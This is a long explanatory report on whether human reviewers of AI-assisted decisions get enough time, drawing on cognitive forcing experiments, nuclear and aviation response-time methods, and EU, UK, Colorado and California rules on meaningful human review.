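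In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs on people recruited online and analyzed the results from 199 of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right about three-quarters of the time. In the first design, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked for it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

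| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the error detection rate, with no significant difference between the three versions. Even so, people using it caught only about half as many errors as people with no AI avoided. From the last column alone, cognitive forcing would appear to have had no effect. Participants also rated the cognitive forcing versions as more complex, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that people often find the most effective ones frustrating.

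The extra step also takes time. In the second puzzle experiment, hurried people who answered before seeing the advice took about a third longer than those who saw it with the puzzle.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

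Physicians who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer did no better than the others. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was wrong on every case in that block, so these figures are also error detection rates. The trial had only 48 people, so the 13-point gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it counts against treating the method as a dependable safeguard. The trial also covered only one diagnostic skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly.

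Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly. A reviewer can evidently overrule many wrong answers without realising that the system has got worse. The researchers suggest that organisations look across thousands of decisions for patterns that no single reviewer could see.

### Slowing the answer down

A delay before the advice appears gives people a chance to form their own view without having to write it down. Park and colleagues (2019) made people deliberate before they saw an algorithm's prediction. Buçinca and colleagues based their 30-second wait on the finding that a slow algorithm improves users' accuracy. The wait did about as well as their other two versions.

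A delay may also change what people think of the answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rated a chatbot's answers as more thoughtful when they arrived after nine or 20 seconds than after two. Reviewers who took the wait as a sign of careful work might check less, though the participants in that experiment did not change how they used the chatbot. But in another study the paper cites, people gave a slow algorithm no credit for its effort because they thought prediction should be easy for it.

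For a clerk with sixty files a day, a 30-second wait per file adds up to half an hour. Little of that time is lost if the clerk starts reading the file during the wait, but a wait that long would not work for a luggage screener with five seconds per bag.

### Sending reviewers only some of the cases

A person who sees fewer cases can spend longer on each, but the aid's worst mistakes may be among the cases nobody sees. In the second student experiment, the AI was right on only 70% of its high-confidence predictions. By the published figures, it made about 16 errors in 40 cases, six of them with high confidence. A rule that sent people only the low-confidence cases would have let those six through, more than a third of the errors.

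Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, suggest adjusting the number of cases a reviewer receives to how busy the reviewer is. Their example is a submarine crew member who monitors cyber-security alerts alongside other duties. Software would estimate the crew's workload from data the vessel already records, such as the number of nearby ships and recent manoeuvres, and hold back minor alerts at busy times. Those can be the times when an intrusion would do the most damage, so the software would separately estimate exposure to attack and let more alerts through when it is high. Nobody has tested the proposal. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that operators could learn to approve whatever reaches them. They would require the system to keep every withheld alert for audit and the operator to review a sample of cases periodically.

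Checking a random sample of the cases that people skip can reveal errors if the sample is large enough. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price for experts to audit medical AI this way. Suppose 1% of the unreviewed cases are wrong. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors (0.99^100), and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. A clerk who spends twenty minutes on each file would need 100 hours to check 300.

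An organisation can also have people review only part of each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and the strength of the evidence, and had AI models score all ten. Human judgements on three aspects, combined with the AI scores, predicted a paper's final score about as well as human judgements on all ten.

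In the simplest version of their method, the value of asking a person about one aspect is

value = *b*² × *v*,

where *v* is how much human judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict, and *b* is how strongly that unpredicted part affects the final decision. The average size of the AI's error doesn't appear in the formula. A program that reads every applicant's rent as 10% too low needs a simple correction, not a reviewer. One that gives everybody the same score for fitness to work, when the real differences are large and decide the claim, leaves a lot for a person to do.

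Giving reviewers three questions to answer could cut the time they need, but the study doesn't show by how much. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, whose writers had the whole paper to judge. A reviewer might still have to read most of the file to answer the three questions.

### Planting known errors

Neely recommends that executives who rely on human oversight test it by planting errors, and that they set thresholds at which the machine must defer. If reviewers miss a planted error, the office has to correct it before it takes effect.

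One planted file a day would be one of the sixty the clerk reviews. After twenty working days, a clerk who had caught ten of the twenty planted errors would have a measured catch rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. If ten clerks caught 100 of 200 between them, the range would narrow to roughly 43% to 57%. An office can therefore use planted errors to find out within a month whether its review works, but it needs much longer to judge one clerk fairly.

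Planted errors have to resemble the ones the aid makes. Participants in the study by Rastogi and colleagues rejected about half or more of the reversed predictions while disagreeing with few of the others, so planted errors that are too easy to spot would make a review look better than it is. The researchers also limited the number of errors they planted, because people who see too many obvious errors may stop trusting the aid.

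Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare. But Rastogi and colleagues planted errors only to measure checking. An experiment would have to compare how many of the aid's own errors people catch with and without planted errors to show that planting them improves checking.

### Capping the caseload

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on part of the work, such as borderline grades or the kinds of answer the AI was likely to mark too generously.

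With a daily cap on files, reviewers no longer have to make that choice. The benefits clerk has 480 minutes a day and needs 20 for each file, so the cap would be 24 files. The other 36 must go to more staff, wait in a queue or go out unreviewed. Reviewers may keep their hurried habits even with more time, so an office that introduces a cap should plant errors to test whether they are checking again.

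Judging first and waiting for the advice both add steps to a review that already needs twenty minutes, so they are hard to fit into eight minutes per file. A general explanation of the aid's reasoning may save a few minutes, but mostly by making people quicker to accept good advice. Linking to the evidence or asking about only part of the file is more likely to shorten the check itself, but no test of either has varied the deadline and counted the errors caught.

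Until such a test exists, it is safer for this office to have the clerk check fewer files. The clerk could use 20 of the 24 daily checks on the files most likely to be wrong and the other four on a random sample of the rest. The random sample would reach 300 files after 75 working days. An office whose program changes more often than that would need to make a larger share of its checks random.

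## Time limits for human action in nuclear plants, aircraft and cars

Before a system goes into use, safety engineers often have to decide whether they can count on a person to act in time. They compare the time available with the time the person would need, and if the person would be too slow, they give the job to a machine or change the design.

### Available and required time in a nuclear plant

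A US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets the minimum times that a nuclear plant's safety analysis must allow for operators to start or control a safety system. If the plant needs the action sooner, an automatic system has to do it. Bainbridge's demand for automatic responses to very fast failures follows the same principle. The times in the standard's 1994 edition are deliberately cautious, and operators should be able to act faster in practice. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) also mentions a general "30-minute rule" for how long control room operators should have before they must act.

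The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares available time with required time in more detail when a plant wants to rely on its staff instead of fire barriers during a fire. A typical job is reopening by hand a valve that closed because the fire damaged its wiring. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) defines available time as the period between the cue for an action and the harm that follows if nobody takes it. Required time consists of diagnosis, which covers examining the data and deciding to act, and implementation, which covers fetching tools, walking to the valve, turning it and checking that it worked.

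Under the guidance, an action that a crew finishes in time in only one attempt out of three is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under varying conditions. To show that an action is reliable, engineers calculate how long the plant can go without it, allowing for some fires destroying equipment much faster than others. They then time a crew rehearsing the action, compare the two times and allow for whatever the rehearsal left out. In a real fire, the crew may meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke or water on the floor. Other crews may be less strong or more sensitive to pressure. The NRC also wants enough time for people to recover from a first mistake.

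In 2004 the NRC asked a panel of experts how much more time crews might need in a fire than in a rehearsal. The panel's work suggested that the available time should be double the rehearsal time, so a job that took 12 minutes would need 24. The NRC published the factor of two as an illustration and said that analysts need not always use it. The factor is based on expert judgement, not on measurements of crews in fires.

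The amount of analysis needed depends on how much time the crew has and how complicated the job is. If the crew has several hours for a simple job, a short justification is enough. If it has at most a few tens of minutes for a complicated one, the NRC warns that a yes-or-no test of this kind may be impossible. Plants must also repeat the rehearsals periodically. When a crew fails one, the plant must change the action, fix whatever delayed the crew or protect the equipment in some other way.

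### From a time margin to a chance of error

Risk analysts estimate how likely an operator is to fail, as well as whether there is enough time. One method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It starts with a 1% chance of error for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking a task needs, and a 0.1% chance for a simple action such as pressing a button. The analyst then multiplies these figures by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and available time.

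*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) defines the levels of available time by the margin, the available time minus the required time. The table gives the multipliers for diagnosis while a reactor is running.

| Level | Margin | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Negative | – | 100% |
| Barely adequate | Zero | 10 | 10% |
| Nominal | Small | 1 | 1% |
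| Extra | Less than the required time | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Expansive | More than the required time | 0.01 | 0.01% |

*The last two levels also require more than 30 minutes for diagnosis.*

If a diagnosis takes 40 minutes, a crew with exactly that long has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, compared with 0.01% for a crew with 90 minutes.

No experiment measured a thousandfold improvement. Boring and Blackman match the levels to a table in an older method, which estimates how likely control room staff are to diagnose an abnormal event within a minute, 20 minutes, 30 minutes, an hour or a day. But they write that SPAR-H's credits for favourable conditions came from expert judgement and have no direct link to that method or to empirical data. In *Simulation and Non-Simulation Based Human Reliability Analysis Approaches*, Boring, Shirley and colleagues (2014) conclude that nobody has satisfactorily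 demonstrated the accuracy of the error probabilities such methods produce.

They also criticise treating time and stress as independent, because a shortage of time causes stress. SPAR-H counts the actual shortage under available time and the feeling of being rushed under stress. This separates the two meanings of time pressure, but an analyst can easily count one problem twice. Whaley and colleagues therefore tell analysts to mark down more than one condition only if each affects performance in its own right. For example, the analyst should count time if the crew's main difficulty is that it has five minutes to act, and complexity if the main difficulty is several faults and misleading instruments at once.

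When a task includes both thinking and acting, the analyst first sets aside enough time for the action and leaves the rest for diagnosis. For a benefits clerk, the action is a click, so almost all of the time goes to diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues stress that the time required for diagnosis includes gathering the information, going through it and getting any permission needed, as well as deciding. By this standard, the two seconds a clerk needs to choose "approve" don't show how long the check takes.

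### The 1984 reliability curve

SPAR-H sorts time into five levels. An earlier method, the Human Cognitive Reliability model, treats it as continuous. Hannaman and colleagues developed the model in 1984 for the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US power industry. It estimates the probability that a crew has still not responded at time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = exp(−[((*t*/*T*) − *B*) / *A*]^*C*).

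*T* is the median response time, by which half of crews have responded. The other three numbers depend on whether the task involves skilled routine, following a known rule or working out an unfamiliar problem, categories that come from the engineer Jens Rasmussen.

| Kind of task | *A* | *B* | *C* | No response by 2*T* | No response by 3*T* | Time for 99% to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
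| Skilled routine | 0.407 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2% | 0.03% | 2.2*T* |
| Following a rule | 0.601 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 12% | 3% | 3.9*T* |
| Solving a problem | 0.791 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 19% | 8% | 5.8*T* |

On all three curves, a deadline set at the median time leaves half of the crews unfinished. The effect of the NRC panel's factor of two depends on the task. If the rehearsing crew was typical, doubling its time would leave 2% of crews unfinished on a routine job but 19% on an unfamiliar problem.

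In a standard example, a reactor fails to shut down automatically and the crew has to insert the control rods by hand. Crews typically take 25 seconds, which the analyst raises by 28% to 32 seconds to account for stress. The crew has 79 seconds available, or 2.47 times the estimated response time. At that ratio, the curve for skilled, routine actions gives a 0.3% chance that the crew will not respond in time.

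That figure depends heavily on how the analyst classifies the task and whether they allow for stress. It rises to 6% if the analyst decides that the crew is following a rule, and to 13% if the crew is solving a problem. It falls to 0.02% if the analyst keeps the task as skilled routine but leaves out the allowance for stress. An error of a few seconds in the median can therefore change the result by more than a factor of ten.

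The institute then timed crews in plant simulators to test the model. Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988), in *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, reported that the model's basic hypotheses were "partially valid" and needed more work. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) also found that timings from a full-scale simulator agreed with the basic framework. But the results were very sensitive to which kind of behaviour the analyst picked, and the paper questioned the proposed ways of estimating the median.

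The institute's later version of the method dropped the three kinds of thinking and instead groups tasks by how the plant prompts the response, for example whether operators react to an alarm or have to act before a reading reaches a limit. An analyst can look that up in the plant's procedures, but largely has to guess what kind of thinking a crew will do. The later version kept the idea that response times spread widely around a median.

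More recently, Park, Boring and colleagues (2024) described software that simulates how operators work through a plant's written procedures. Its developers calibrate it with data from people in simulators. Analysts can use it to estimate when an operator will act, whereas SPAR-H estimates only whether the action will fail.

### Pilots and the four-second assumption

Aircraft makers also have to make assumptions about how quickly pilots will respond. The Boeing 737 MAX had flight control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a mistaken activation within about four seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, MCAS had activated repeatedly because of false readings from a single sensor.

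The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised the assumption in a 2019 report. Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the nose went down, but had not reproduced all the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the accidents, the controls also shook to warn of a stall, and the pilots received alerts that their speed and altitude readings disagreed. The board recommended that manufacturers account for the effect of several alerts at once. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

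In the NRC's terms, Boeing had timed a rehearsal that left out the conditions most likely to slow people down. People can also respond quickly without correctly diagnosing the problem. On the first flight that crashed, the captain countered the nose-down movement more than 20 times, but the crew never switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using. They had about ten minutes, far more than four seconds, but apparently did not work out what was happening.

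Collision-avoidance systems give pilots a much simpler task. When two aircraft are on course to collide, the system instructs a pilot to climb or descend, and its designers assume the pilot will start within five seconds. If the instruction changes to a steeper climb or reverses, they assume 2.5 seconds. International rules require pilots to follow the instruction even if an air traffic controller says the opposite. Five seconds is enough because pilots train to follow the instruction, and nobody expects them to check whether it is right.

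### Drivers taking back control

Some cars drive themselves until the system reaches its limits and asks the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined the results of 129 studies of how long this takes. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or looking away from the road, and were faster if they had already practised a takeover.

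Drivers also took over faster when the situation was more urgent. This makes it difficult to set a deadline from measured takeover times, because those times depend partly on the deadlines in the experiments. A driver with five seconds before a collision may grab the wheel in two seconds, while a driver with 15 may look around first. The faster response does not prove that two seconds is enough to take over safely.

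The time required depends even more on how well the person must perform. Wagner cites earlier research in which drivers typically needed about ten seconds for basic control of the car and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. The average of 2.7 seconds may be consistent with these figures, because a driver can touch the wheel or brake long before steering steadily and understanding the traffic. Any stated time requirement should therefore specify what the person must be able to do by the end of it.

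UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. If the driver doesn't respond to a signal to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts slowing to a stop. It may act sooner after a severe failure. Ten seconds is well over the average time drivers take to first respond, but well under the 30 to 40 seconds they take to regain adequate control.

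The regulation requires the car to brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent. As under the nuclear rule, the machine does whatever the person could not do in time. The default is also fairly safe, because the car comes to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. An inattentive driver would be in much more danger if the car handed over control after ten seconds.

### Why reviewing a decision is different

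Some of this engineering practice suits decision review well. Engineers time people doing the job instead of assuming a figure, allow for slower people and worse conditions, and finish this testing before anyone depends on the result. Whoever sets a reviewer's workload could likewise compare the time reviewers need with the time they have, and could test them on cases with deliberately inserted errors.

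The cue for action is harder to transfer to other settings. In a nuclear plant, the available time starts when a cue such as an alarm shows that action is necessary, and the NRC requires instruments that make the need visible. The NRC distinguishes preventive actions, which operators take as soon as they know there is a fire, from reactive actions, which require them to detect first that something has gone wrong. Operators may also need more information than the cue provides. For example, if the water level in part of the cooling system is falling because a valve has closed by mistake, they need other instruments to identify the valve.

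No alarm alerts a clerk to a mistaken refusal, so most of the time needed for a review goes to looking for the mistake. Timing how quickly people correct a mistake already pointed out to them would badly underestimate the time a review needs. Response times to collision-avoidance alerts or takeover requests are an even poorer guide, because the person already knows what to do.

Running out of time also has different results in a plant and in a file review. In a plant, an unfinished job leaves a valve in the wrong position, which someone can see. A clerk who has eight minutes for a twenty-minute check can still approve the file, and nothing shows that the check was unfinished. SPAR-H would rate that time as inadequate and put the chance of failure at 100%. The 1984 curve gives the chance that nobody responds, and leaves out crews that respond in time but have misunderstood the problem. It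 therefore fits hurried reviewers poorly, because they nearly always respond.

Of the remedies in the NRC's guidance, automating whatever people cannot do in time is the least suitable for reviewing decisions. It works for a reactor because engineers can specify in advance when a safety system should start, and test that it does. If a benefits office automates the approval because the clerk has too little time, it removes the check and leaves the program's mistakes uncorrected. The guidance's other remedies, assigning more people to a job that takes too long or changing the conditions that slow it down, fit better.

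## What law and official guidance say about review time

Few laws on automated decisions require an office to show that its reviewers have enough time, although a nuclear plant must show this for the operators it relies on. But many laws on automated decisions depend on whether a person was genuinely involved in the decision, and a reviewer with too little time may not have been.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. An organisation can make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person usually has the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the result.

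Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a clerk's approval counts as human involvement. This gives an office a legal reason to put a clerk in the process, and a hurried clerk costs less than a careful one. If the clerk approves a refusal without reading it, the applicant gets neither a considered decision nor Article 22's protections, which are meant for people in that position. They may still have a separate right to appeal under benefits law.

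### European data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify how long a person must spend on a decision. Under 2017 guidelines from a working party of EU data protection authorities, human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's profiles without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. This passage doesn't mention time either, but considering all the data takes time. A 40-page file with 300 words on each page takes 48 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

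The EU's Court of Justice broadened the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling sets no minimum time for review by the lender's staff, but a loan officer who has no time to look beyond the score will probably draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. That is useful evidence of heavy reliance on the score, though the same pattern could occur if the score was very accurate and officers checked it carefully.

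In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had examined the cases and that two employees had to agree on each closure. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. It concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. The drivers won largely because the court expected Uber to prove that the review was real. The judges did not need to know how many minutes the employees had spent, which the drivers could hardly have found out.

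The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dealt with time more directly in the workload section of its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It wrote that human intervention becomes less meaningful as the reviewer's time gets shorter, but that there is "no ideal time unit" because the right amount depends on the context. It suggested that organisations ask how long reviewers usually have, how this relates to the nature of the decision, and whether reviewers must complete a minimum number each day. It also warned that targets may leave reviewers without enough time or lead them not to take it.

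The document recommends that, before putting an algorithm into use, organisations measure how much time reviewers need, if necessary by walking through invented cases with them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The document is "not a checklist", and ignoring its workload questions would not in itself break the law. The regulator planned to publish a revised version later in 2025.

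The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, but the Act does not name time as a factor. The Act also lets organisations automate most decisions if they provide safeguards, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. An office whose clerks only click "approve" therefore has less reason to claim that they review every decision. It could call the decisions automated and have the clerks properly review the ones that people contest.

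The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, addresses caseloads in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance. It asks organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend "appropriate time" on their tasks. The guidance defines neither phrase and presents both measures as ways to meet the ICO's expectations, not as rules. The ICO also says organisations should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and could test reviewers by deliberately giving them misleading information. An auditor would learn more from these measures than from the advice on caseloads and time.

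### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess benefit claims, job applicants and borrowers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

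Neither article specifies how long a review should take or requires organisations to allow enough time for one. A lawyer could argue that time is part of the "necessary support". But Article 26 leaves organisations free to organise their resources and activities when they carry out the oversight, and an employer could argue that this freedom includes setting caseloads.

A system's instructions for use may be a better basis for arguing that reviewers need enough time. The maker has to describe the oversight measures in them, and organisations that use the system have to follow them. If the instructions said that each file needs twenty minutes of checking, a benefits office that allowed eight would struggle to show it had followed them. Makers have little commercial reason to write this, since a tool that needs so much checking is harder to sell.

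The Act sets a numerical requirement for oversight in one case. When a system identifies someone at a distance from biometric data such as their face, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Adding a second reviewer does not make up for too little time. In the earlier example of the benefits clerk, one eight-minute review caught one in six of the program's errors. Two such reviews would catch 31% if the reviewers missed errors independently, compared with 67% for a single twenty-minute review.

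These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado's "time reasonably necessary"

Colorado has gone further by including time in a list of evidence. The General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers technology that an organisation uses to "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring. If the result is bad for the person, the organisation must explain what part the technology played, let the person correct wrong data and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. These duties don't apply if the technology did not materially influence the decision, so an organisation has a reason to claim that its staff judged the case themselves.

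The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, proposed two tests for that claim. The first was whether the machine's output had more than a trivial effect, and whether the person deciding had seen the primary evidence or only the output. The second was whether other information had played a significantly larger role, and whether the person had the knowledge and authority to decide based on it. Neither test included how much time the person had. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, submitted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, the department's interim draft in October adopted the second test.

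The state's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted wording as it affects recruitment. If a tool gives an applicant a score and the employer sees it before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed other substantial information and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so. Evidence about the person's authority and expertise also counts.

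Staney describes an example in the rules in which a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. An employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

The phrase "time reasonably necessary" amounts to comparing the time available with the time required, much as the NRC does for nuclear plants. It specifies no number of minutes, and the employer has to supply the evidence. But it does not oblige anyone to give reviewers more time. An employer that allows thirty seconds per applicant can comply by accepting that the law covers its tool and sending the notices.

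The rules also cover the later review that a rejected person can request. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set no minimum time for this review. It would have required organisations to finish within 45 days and keep a record including "Review timestamps", and would have barred them from using automated decision tools to assist in the review. Staney reports that the adopted rules keep the 45-day limit and the ban on AI help.

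A limit of 45 days can itself put reviewers under pressure. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants at once, 5% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 250 hours, nearly all of the roughly 256 hours one person works in 45 days. SIFMA (2026), a trade association for the securities industry, asked the state to let firms refuse reviews where it is commercially unreasonable to reassess high-volume decisions, such as refusals of credit cards or job applications. The August draft already had firms weigh the cost of a review and the availability of reviewers against the harm to the person.

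The draft also stated that some requests need much less work than others. When a shop refuses someone a credit card, a reviewer might only have to confirm that the program worked and the credit score was below the cut-off. When a tenant loses a lease because the data omitted that an investigation had cleared them, a reviewer needs to read the new evidence. If "reasonably necessary" follows the same logic, ten minutes could be enough for one review but not for another.

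Colorado's law is not currently enforceable. Staney reports that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December, and that a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Under the law, only the attorney general can bring a case, and organisations have 60 days to correct a violation.

### California and the doctors who refuse insurance claims

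California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027. They cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) summarises the three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

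The three conditions do not include time for review, although the second is hard to meet without it. The rules do not apply to a business that meets all three. In Colorado, by contrast, a tool can be covered even when it only assists the person who makes the decision.

Health insurance laws are more specific about what the reviewer must do. A 2024 California law lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the professional must consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances. An Arizona law in force since July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement. California's time limits are maximums, such as five working days for a routine request. They protect patients from delay, and a refusal made in one second would comply with them.

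A duty to consider the patient's history would still prohibit the practice former Cigna employees described, in which doctors signed batches of refusals without seeing any records. An inspector could check the computer logs to see whether anybody had opened the files, without having to argue about whether 1.2 seconds is long enough.

The texts differ in what they require and in what happens when the human part of a decision is inadequate.

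| Text | Words about the reviewer's time | Consequence of inadequate human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | None | The automated decision is lawful only in limited cases, usually with safeguards |
| Dutch consultation document | "enough time", but "no ideal time unit" | The same as under the GDPR |
| UK Act of 2025 | None | The decision is usually lawful with safeguards |
| ICO guidance | "appropriate time" and "a manageable caseload" | The same as under the UK Act |
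| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | None | The maker or user may have breached its oversight duties |
| Colorado rules | "time reasonably necessary" | The organisation owes notices, corrections and sometimes a review |
| California privacy rules | None | The business owes notices and, with exceptions, an opt-out or appeal |
| California insurance law | Only upper limits | The refusal may be unlawful |

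### A general standard

Lawmakers who want reviewers to have enough time can set a general standard, list factors to consider, or specify a numerical minimum. The GDPR and the AI Act use general standards. A standard such as "meaningful" review can cover both a photograph that takes seconds to check and a disability claim that takes hours, and it doesn't need revising each time the technology changes. A company can't meet it just by showing that reviewers spent a set amount of time on each case, and a court that suspects a sham can look at everything the reviewers did.

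The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how much review counts as more than a token gesture. A low rate of changed decisions, like Poland's 0.58%, is weak evidence of inadequate review, because the program may simply make few mistakes. Planting errors and counting how many the clerks catch would give better evidence, but the law sets no pass mark. An office whose clerks caught ten out of fifty could argue that this was more than a token gesture.

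A general standard is easiest to enforce when the organisation has to prove that its review was real, as Uber had to. Otherwise the case depends on records that only the organisation could have kept, and it may not have kept any.

### A list of factors

Colorado, California and the Dutch regulator all break the standard into parts, so companies know what to record and inspectors know what to ask for. Businesses have also sought such lists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* called for "objective indicators" of meaningful human involvement, such as the authority to consider additional factors and reject a recommendation.

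None of those indicators concerns time. A reviewer with 350 cases in a seven-hour day could have full authority to consider more information and reject any recommendation, but would have only 72 seconds per case. An organisation could therefore satisfy every indicator while giving reviewers too little time to carry out the review.

Where adequate review time is a listed requirement, an inspector trying to prove a breach could calculate the time available for each decision from the number of decisions and the hours worked. The time needed is harder to establish. The inspector could have several competent people check a sample of the same files to a stated standard, and time them. If the office allows eight minutes per file and most of these people need about twenty, the office would have to explain how its clerks finish in eight. It might have a good explanation, such as that its clerks are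 more experienced than the people in the test.

Crenshaw objected to Colorado's October draft because it presumed that an output had influenced anyone who saw it and reached the same result. A trained reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption, so Crenshaw argued that the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". This is a fair point about using agreement as evidence, and it also applies to the Polish figure. But the presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and a company that gave its reviewers enough time should be able to do that fairly easily. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. An estimate would be useful, since reviewers' time may be a large part of those costs.

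Good training and clear authority can't make up for a shortage of time when the reviewer has no chance to open the file. An inspector who weighs all the listed factors together may overlook this.

### A minimum in numbers

None of the laws on automated decisions described here sets a minimum review time, but US rules for medical laboratories come close. After press reports in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing cancers, the federal government limited each technician to 100 slides in 24 hours, examined over at least eight hours, or an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. The limit also applies to technicians who use a machine to pick out suspicious areas. A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at those areas, as one if they examine all of it by hand, and as one and a half if they do both.

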